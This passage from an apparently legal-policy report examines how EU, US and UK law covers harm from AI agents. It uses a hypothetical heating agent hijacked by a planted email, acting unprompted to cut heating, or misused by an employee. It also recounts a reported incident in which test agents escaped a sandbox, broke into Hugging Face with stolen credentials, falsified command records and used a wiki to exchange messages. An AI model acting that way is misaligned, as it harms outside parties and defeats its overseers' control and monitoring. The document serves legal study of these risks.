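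The scoring system's provider must therefore meet the stricter standard when the agent acts on its own and the more lenient one when a criminal directs it, although the same lock on the settings would stop the agent in both cases. This supports Nolte and colleagues' criticism that the split is artificial.

Whichever paragraph applies, the duty falls on the provider of the system that the agent damaged. It does not require anyone to make the agent safer. The same is true when an agent breaks into another company's system. The agent's deployer is then clearly an outsider, but Article 15 places the duty to resist the attack on the target's provider, and only if the target is high-risk, which the contractor's booking system is not.

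### What the neighbouring articles add

Other articles partly fill the gap for high-risk systems. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of such misuse as part of a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life.

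These articles cover variant C better than Article 15 does. An employee who turns off the heating out of spite is using the agent outside its purpose, and a provider can foresee that some employees will bear grudges. The provider should consider a minimum temperature that no user can override. The mention of other AI systems also helps when one agent interferes with another system, because nobody then has to decide whether software can be a "party".

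Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harm that emerges in real use and providers did not anticipate. The objection is strong for agents that develop new strategies over weeks, but weaker for the heating agent, because a minimum temperature limits the harm whatever causes it.

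Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stop them if necessary. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without human involvement. A stop button does little for tenants if the agent shuts off the heating at two in the morning and nobody checks until nine. Requiring a person to approve any heating shutdown would help in variants A and B, but in variant C that person might be the malicious employee.

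Article 26 would require the property manager, as deployer, to take technical and organisational measures to use the agent according to its instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the instructions required customers to restrict which emails the agent could act on, a manager that ignored them would be in breach. Article 26 would add little if the instructions didn't mention such a restriction. Gardhouse and colleagues find it concerning that the Act requires so little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions and may have the greatest control over it in use.

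Under Article 25, however, a deployer takes on all the duties of a provider, including those in Article 15, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a heating company would take on these duties if it bought an ordinary office agent and put it in charge of safety valves.

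The original provider must then help the new one. Under the July amendments, this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The heating company could then be legally responsible for the agent's resistance to hijacking without the access or information it needs to test that resistance properly, so it would be safer not to use the agent for that purpose.

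### Which agents are high-risk?

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers certain products, such as medical devices, and their safety components, if EU product law requires an independent assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises agent providers to ask what deployers will use an agent for, and what uses are reasonably foreseeable, instead of whether the technology is high-risk.

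The Annex III entry relevant to the heating agent is critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it as covering AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. To fall under it, the agent would have to be both a safety component and part of the heating supply.

The July amendments changed the definition of "safety component". It covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience are excluded, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The manager bought the agent to save time and money, which suggests that it is excluded. But a heating control that fails during a cold spell can make people ill, as it did in the example. Recital 7 of the amending regulation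 emphasises the provider's intended purpose, but under the binding text the danger is enough, so the agent may be a safety component even though nobody bought it for safety.

The requirement of heating supply is harder to meet. The Act's recitals justify the category on the ground that infrastructure failures can endanger life and health on a large scale. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines limit the category to AI systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and exclude those that merely inform or optimise. Adjusting the radiators in 300 rented flats looks more like using heat than supplying it. The heating agent is therefore probably not high-risk, although it would be more likely to qualify if the manager ran its own boiler plant for all the flats.

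Small changes to the product or its marketing could change the answer:

| Version of the agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for office work and heating schedules in rented flats | Probably not | It does not protect a heating supply network |
| Sold for any business task, with no consistent exclusion of high-risk uses | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Its intended purpose would include high-risk uses |
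| Sold for office work and for assessing applicants' creditworthiness | Yes | The Act lists creditworthiness assessment as high-risk |
| Sold to a district heating company to keep its pipes from freezing or bursting | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of heating |

The second version matters most for general-purpose agents. Under the draft guidelines, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful must exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. On this view, many general agents would be high-risk by default, but their providers can easily avoid this by excluding those uses everywhere. Most will presumably do so, and most general agents will probably remain outside Article 15.

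A customer who ignores the exclusion may become the provider under Article 25, but the exclusion does not make the agent any harder to hijack. A provider of an agent outside the high-risk category owes no duty under Article 15, however much access its customers give the agent. The developer of the underlying model may have separate duties under Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

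### Start dates, guidance and standards

The amended Article 113 delays the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses, which would cover the district heating company's agent, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for products and their safety components now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Even then, older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the date of the first unit determines whether a system qualifies. A software firm that lawfully sold one copy of its agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For agents, the scope of the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably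 should, since a new model can be much more or less resistant to hijacking than the old one.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but in July 2026 the law blog Data Protection Report (2026) still described them as forthcoming. A provider that follows harmonised standards, which the Commission approves, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found the Act's definition of robustness insufficiently specified and described as uncertain how much detail the standards would add. A company building an agent today therefore has little official guidance on how much resistance to prompt injection is enough.

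Existing guidance on agents mainly concerns whether the rules apply. The Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 June 2026, cover "complex or agentic systems", according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. They are not binding, and their general part does not discuss who counts as an unauthorised third party. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would be the natural place to settle that question. A new annex includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that assessment bodies use when they apply for approval, but it imposes no duty on the agents' providers.

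A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the July amendments repeat it in the AI Act. The rule does not cover Article 15's robustness requirements, so a provider would still have to deal with variant B separately.

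### Fines without compensation

Public authorities enforce Article 15. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is normally the higher figure, but it is the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million would therefore be fined at most €300,000, less than the €480,000 loss in the example.

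The software firm built its agent on another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise the agent. The Commission's AI Office does so instead, with some exceptions, when the same company or group supplies both the model and the system. Victims can complain to the authorities, which can investigate and order changes. But the fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget, and the Act gives neither the tenants nor the contractor a claim for damages. They would have to sue under other laws, where a breach of Article 15 might serve as evidence.

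## Do the rules for frontier developers cover agents they run in-house?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, but these laws only partly cover agents used in-house. A developer usually tests and uses a new model in-house before selling access to it. During that period the company is both provider and deployer, and its agents may be more capable than any on the market while running with fewer safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fitted that description. The EU's duties arguably begin only when a model reaches the market. The state laws cover internal use more clearly, but they mostly require reports of deaths, injuries or enormous losses, and nobody has reported any of these from the Hugging Face intrusion.

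### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the large-scale risks that these providers must address.

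A risk is systemic only if it can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, so harm to one outsider is not enough. Even if Article 55 covers the model behind the property manager's heating agent, a failure that left 300 flats cold for one night would not be a systemic risk. A flaw that let a single email hijack thousands of such agents might be.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI signed in 2025 (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to analyse loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The signatory must decide in advance how much of this risk is acceptable,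 and add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk exceeds that level.

The chapter's security measures have the narrower aim of preventing theft and unauthorised use of the model. They treat the model itself as a possible insider threat that might copy itself out of the company, and they suggest a sandbox as one safeguard. A good sandbox also protects third parties, but that isn't its main purpose here. If an agent breaks into another company's servers without copying its own model, the security measures may have achieved their aim, and only the measures on loss of control and cyber offence would address the break-in.

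Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

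Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidance includes the same assurance. A company that is unsure whether it must report therefore has less reason to hold back.

The Code also refers to near misses, a category that does not appear in the Act. According to Hennis, a signatory must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion, when agents reached the internet and took over its package store. If the Code covered those agents, OpenAI had good reason to reassess its safeguards before restarting its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

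As under Article 15, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm WSGR. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR, 2026).

### The exemption for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself, for its intended purpose.

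The exemption arguably covers OpenAI's test, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI was testing and did not intend to release. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes for this reason that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Article 55's duties start when a model is placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

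*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reads the exemption more narrowly. It argues that the Act does not distinguish between internal and external use, so a provider puts a system into service when its own staff start using it. The model inside that system then also comes under the Act. A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

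Recital 97 supports this view because it exempts purely internal use from the duties for models only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot would struggle to meet that condition.

The narrower reading is more convincing for everyday work than for tests. An agent that writes production code is already doing the job it was built for, whereas OpenAI was still measuring what its model could do. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's test probably does not count as such testing, even though its agents attacked Hugging Face in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

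OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. DIGITAL SME points out that Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. According to OpenAI, one agent running on Sol repeated a break-in technique on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Tests of a model that customers can already use are not "prior to" its release. OpenAI could reply that it tested Sol without the commercial version's safeguards, but Article 55 applies to the underlying model, which was on the market.

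Sol's release may have brought the internal model under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If the internal model came from the same run as Sol, there is a good argument that it was already on the market. If it came from a separate run, the exemption probably covers the test. Whether the Act protects a victim would then depend on a technical detail that the victim cannot check.

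The exemption has a sensible purpose, since society benefits when companies look for dangerous capabilities before release. But a company would also owe the fewest duties for its most capable model as long as it only tested that model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use. Exempt research must still comply with other EU law, so Article 2(8) is no defence to a data-protection claim, for example.

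### Was the intrusion a serious incident?

If Article 55 applied, OpenAI had to report the intrusion only if it was a "serious incident". The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires at least one of the following results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
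- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died or fell ill. A platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and copying code and data probably does not seriously harm property. The best argument concerns fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. The agents used 14 people's credentials and obtained some private data. The AI Office would still have to identify an obligation that someone had infringed.

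The Code strengthens the case for reporting, because its deadlines expressly cover serious cybersecurity breaches and the intrusion plainly was one. However, a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

OpenAI informed the AI Office. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told EU officials about unauthorised cyber activity by its AI. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained access to three outside organisations, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

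Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, reports Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing, the Commission is already asking leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of.

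OpenAI's later reporting does little to clarify the threshold. The company filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, although Hennis doubts that this met the definition. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The Hugging Face intrusion happened about three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which is a further obstacle to a fine.

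### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used in-house gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

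A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. The intrusion fits both descriptions well, apart from the scale of the harm.

SB 53 sets no security standard for sandboxes, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. OpenAI's duty under this law to prevent the intrusion therefore depended largely on what it had promised to do. This favours companies that make vague promises, although each must at least describe how it handles internal use.

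California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm. For example, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion fits none of the three.

The fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was uncertain whether the intrusion met all these conditions. Public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about tests was arguably met, because this test was designed to measure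 hacking ability, not to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena considered the increased risk hardest to establish, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

The case for reporting became stronger in August. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had falsified records of their commands, which looks much more like deception against monitoring. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but the definition also covers subverting technical controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the intrusion a "warning shot" about agents that work around controls and take dangerous actions nobody ordered. That makes it harder to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk. A cautious company would have filed a report, but one that did not would still have a respectable defence.

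SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature had in-house models in mind. The report needs little else besides the date and a brief summary, and Arnold and Llerena object that these are unlikely to explain how an agent escaped or whether the company missed earlier warnings.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is small compared with the fine of up to €600 million that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face under Article 55.

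Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Huxiu notes that it covers development, although its main disclosure duties still begin with deployment. It requires annual third-party audits, which Huxiu describes as an indirect check on development. Audits could matter more than incident reports for in-house agents, because an auditor can examine how a company responds to warnings before anyone outside the company is harmed. However, Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting how officials share findings from companies' internal-use assessments with others, including the federal government.

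### Federal proposals and promises

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. Lieu cited the intrusion as a reason for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), but the bill might not have covered it.

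The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. Incidents would include ten or more deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, an AI system hiding its actions from monitors, and loss of control. The last two require no injury or financial loss, so the intrusion might have qualified. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test.

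The Department of Homeland Security, which would bring the case, could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill partly supports this argument because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that such testing continued until its staff stopped the run. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

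If the bill became law, the department could order a company to shut down a system after a covered incident. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, contains only voluntary commitments. Such commitments do not by themselves let a regulator fine a company that ignores them.

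### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute for frontier developers. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and publishes research on them. Developers give the institute access by agreement, and it cannot order them to change a model, stop a test or report an incident. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies also made non-binding promises to the British and South Korean governments to publish safety frameworks and set limits on acceptable risk. If a British company's unreleased agent escaped, any duty to prevent or report the harm would have to come from general law, such as data-protection rules.

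### Deadlines and the victim

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion. The table shows how each regime would apply if its reporting period began that day.

| Regime | Duty to prevent the intrusion? | Duty to report it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for Sol if the risk was systemic; doubtful for the internal model | Arguable | July 25 under the Code |
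| California's SB 53 | Only through OpenAI's own framework | Arguable | August 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | July 23 if it had applied |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not law; would require a means of shutdown | Probably not, because of the testing exclusion | August 4 if it had applied |
| White House accord | No; signed afterwards and voluntary | No | None |
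| UK | No frontier statute | No frontier statute | None |

The start of the reporting period is open to dispute. On July 5, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. If that was already a critical safety incident, California's 15-day period ended on July 20, before OpenAI had told the public anything. Arguably it was not, because the damage was still internal and the wider danger was less obvious. Because the reporting periods start at discovery or awareness, a company with poor monitoring may get more time than one that notices a problem at once.

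The reports under the EU and California rules go to public authorities, not to the victim. Hugging Face had to wait for OpenAI to tell it who was responsible. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such records would help victims bring a claim, but neither Article 55 nor SB 53 gives victims a right to compensation.

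## Do cybersecurity laws protect outsiders from a company's own agent?

Cybersecurity laws apply to many agents that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover, probably including the property manager's heating agent. But they mainly protect computer systems and data, so they help outsiders most when the harm starts with an intrusion or involves personal information. Among the main laws of this kind in the EU, the UK and the US, only data-protection law expressly gives victims a claim for damages, and it would help the tenants more than the contractor.

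### Which agents count as products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that a business supplies in the EU and that connect to a device or network. The Act isn't limited to sensitive uses, so it can cover an agent that books repairs as well as one that runs a power station. Mishcon de Reya concludes that most AI agents fall within its scope.

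That may be too broad, because many businesses never install their agents and only log in to them through a browser. Under the Act, processing on remote servers counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for designing that processing and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the software firm supplies the property manager with an app that depends on the firm's servers, the servers are part of the product, but there may be no product if the firm sells only access to a website. According to the Act's recitals, another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to software sold as an online service.

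The underlying model raises a similar problem. Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model, but the model is arguably outside the product because the software firm did not design it and probably reaches it over the internet. The firm still has to assess the risks of its own product in foreseeable use, including the risk of connecting a model vulnerable to prompt injection to a heating system.

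The Act does not cover an agent that a company builds only for itself, because nobody supplies it on the market. The unreleased agents that broke into Hugging Face are therefore excluded. The Act also imposes no duties on a company that merely uses a product, so the property manager could give the agent far too much access without breaching the Act.

### What the manufacturer must do about hijacking

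From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must design its product with cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Annex I lists more specific requirements, which apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes them relevant. They include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and protection of data and commands against changes the user has not authorised. The product must also limit the damage an incident can do and record relevant internal activity, although users can opt out of the recording.

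In variant A, the requirement on unauthorised access is hard to apply because the sender of the planted email never logs in to anything. The requirement to protect commands fits better, because the email changes what the agent does without the manager's permission. If the agent came with the power to turn the heating off completely, the software firm would also have to explain why that was a secure default setting.

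Annex I also requires products to reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". This more plausibly covers specific attacks that the manufacturer knows will work on its product than general weaknesses such as prompt injection. Read literally, the requirement could ban any agent that reads outside text, since prompt injection is well known and has no complete fix. The narrower reading also fits the general duty, which asks for appropriate rather than perfect security. A firm that shipped an agent unchanged after its own testers had hijacked it with a particular email would have little defence.

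After the sale, the manufacturer must still test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. It must also have a policy for receiving reports of flaws from outside researchers. These duties suit agents because attackers' methods change quickly.

The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

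The manufacturer must also inform affected users. In variant A, these are the property manager and possibly other customers with the same agent, but not the tenants or the contractor. In variant B, no malicious actor has exploited anything, so the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities does not apply.

The maximum fine for breaching the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

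### Harm to other devices and networks

One requirement in Annex I does protect outsiders from the product itself. The manufacturer must minimise the product's negative impact on "the availability of services provided by other devices or networks". This requirement does not depend on an attacker, so it could cover an agent that misbehaves unprompted as well as one that has been hijacked.

This rule is easiest to apply when a product overwhelms other systems. Suppose the heating agent, looking for a cheap repair slot, sent the contractor's website thousands of requests a minute until the site crashed. The product would have made the website unavailable, and the software firm should have limited the rate of requests. An older EU rule addresses much the same danger by requiring that radio equipment not harm networks or misuse their resources.

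The contractor's actual loss is harder to treat as a loss of availability. Its booking system stayed online and carried out cancellations that came from a valid login. The contractor could argue that a booking service is not available to customers whose bookings have been deleted. The software firm would answer that deleting records damages the integrity of data, which Annex I treats separately from availability. The firm's argument is stronger, but the result is odd, because a short crash would have affected availability and might have cost the contractor much less than the deletions did.

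The tenants have a somewhat stronger argument based on the wording. A boiler is another device, heating is a service it provides, and the agent made that service unavailable. The text does not expressly limit "services" to digital ones. However, turning heating down is an ordinary function of a heating control, and the requirement appears in a cybersecurity law. A court might therefore treat the shutdown as a safety failure that other laws should deal with.

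One reply to that objection is that the Act uses NIS2's definition of an incident, which covers any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not anyone intended it. The Act's concept of cybersecurity also extends to other people affected by cyber threats. On balance, variant B remains doubtful under the Act, and a tenant would be taking a risk by relying on this requirement alone.

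The requirement also does not cover every serious intrusion. Even if OpenAI had been selling the agents that broke into Hugging Face, copying private code would not have breached the requirement, because copying leaves the victim's service available.

### NIS2 and the companies that use agents

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 Directive regulates organisations that use technology, including deployers of AI agents. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Member states implement it through national law.

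Article 21 requires these organisations to manage risks to the network and information systems they use. They must also prevent or minimise the effects of incidents "on recipients of their services and on other services". The directive takes an all-hazards approach, so it covers accidents and internal failures as well as attacks. The required measures include staff training, access control, supply chain security and plans for keeping services running.

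Article 21 is the provision of EU cybersecurity law that comes closest to covering harm done by a deployer's own agent. If a large district heating company let an agent control its network, and the agent shut off supply to save money, Article 21 would apply even though nobody had attacked the network. The company should have restricted the agent's access and prepared a way to restore heating quickly. Article 21 also refers to "other services", which could include those of a contractor whose booking system the agent disrupted.

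But the property manager is not a district heating company, and property management is not one of the listed sectors. Managing radiators in 300 flats probably does not make the manager an energy supplier either. The software firm might qualify as a provider of cloud or managed services, but it will usually be too small to be covered if it has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

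NIS2's reporting rules also cover harm to outsiders. An incident is significant, and therefore reportable, if it could cause considerable damage to other people or companies. An organisation must warn the authorities within 24 hours and, where appropriate, notify the recipients of its services. The directive itself does not give those recipients, or others harmed by the incident, a right to compensation.

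### The GDPR and the hacked controller

The GDPR covers organisations of every size, including the property manager. Article 32 requires both controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it for them, to take security measures appropriate to the risk. The article covers accidental as well as unlawful destruction, loss, alteration and disclosure of personal data, so it can apply both to a hijacked agent and to one that misbehaves unprompted.

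Article 82 lets people claim compensation for damage, including distress, that results from a breach of the regulation. The controller is not liable if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

The EU's Court of Justice considered that defence in case C-340/21, decided in December 2023. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax authority, and data on more than six million people appeared online. One of those people sued for about €500 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The court reached four conclusions that matter for agents:

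- A successful hack does not by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate.
- The controller, and not the victim, must prove that its security was appropriate.
- The controller is not excused merely because outsiders caused the damage.
- Fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage, if the victim proves the fear and it is well founded.

Suppose the planted email in variant A had made the agent send the tenants' bank details to a criminal. The manager would have to show that its precautions were appropriate, and could not simply blame the sender. It might show, for example, that the agent could not both read strangers' emails and send financial records to new addresses. The manager would struggle if it had given the agent unrestricted access, but might succeed if it had followed good practice and the attack was of a new kind.

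Putting the burden of proof on the deployer especially helps people harmed by agents, because the deployer usually holds the logs. A tenant would still have to prove the damage and its cause, but would not have to work out how the manager had configured its software.

The court ruled similarly on insiders in April 2024, holding in case C-741/21 that a controller cannot avoid liability just by showing that someone acting under its authority disobeyed instructions. If an employee used the agent to leak the tenants' details, the manager would therefore not automatically have a defence.

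Article 82 is a much safer basis for claims about leaked or deleted information than for claims about harm from lost heating, such as illness or frozen pipes. A tenant could argue that the heating settings for a named person's flat are personal data, and that the agent caused the tenant's illness by altering them. This argument is untested, and the manager would reply that the cold made the tenant ill, not inaccurate or missing data.

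The contractor's position is even worse, because the GDPR protects personal data, not a company's revenue. The contractor's bookings probably contained customers' names and addresses, but the contractor was the controller of that data. Customers who suffered damage might sue the contractor, which would have to justify giving the manager a login that could delete other people's appointments.

The contractor could try to pass such claims on to the manager. In variant B, the agent used the data for the manager's own purpose, cheaper repairs, so the manager was arguably a controller too. That argument is weaker in variant A because the attacker chose the purpose. In either variant, the contractor would recover only what it had paid its customers, not the €400,000 in lost business.

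### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's security duty and right to compensation after leaving the EU. British courts may consider C-340/21 but need not follow it. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal took a broadly similar approach, holding that people whose pension statements had gone to old addresses could seek compensation for a well-founded fear of misuse without having to show a minimum level of seriousness. A British tenant whose bank details leaked would therefore have a claim broadly like an EU tenant's. A tenant left without heat would face the same doubts as in the EU.

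Unlike the EU with its Cyber Resilience Act, the UK has no general security law for software products. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 sets minimum requirements for consumer smart devices, such as a ban on easily guessed default passwords. It would cover a smart thermostat sold to households, but not an agent sold to businesses as software.

The main British counterpart to NIS2 is a set of 2018 regulations, which a bill now before Parliament would expand. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists data centres, managed service providers, designated critical suppliers and companies that control large electrical loads among the newly regulated groups. Property managers are not among them. The software firm might be a managed service provider if it runs the agent inside its customers' systems, but the bill excludes small firms from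 that category.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require a first report within 24 hours of an incident and a fuller one within 72. Data centres and providers of digital or managed services would also have to tell any customers the incident had probably harmed. The contractor is not the software firm's customer, so it would receive no such notice. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, expects the duties to take effect only around 2028.

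The government addressed AI agents late in the bill's passage. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which agents behave unexpectedly or exceed their instructions. He announced a specialist team to respond to such incidents and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

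A week later, the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent similar ones, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation and secondary legislation are to follow.

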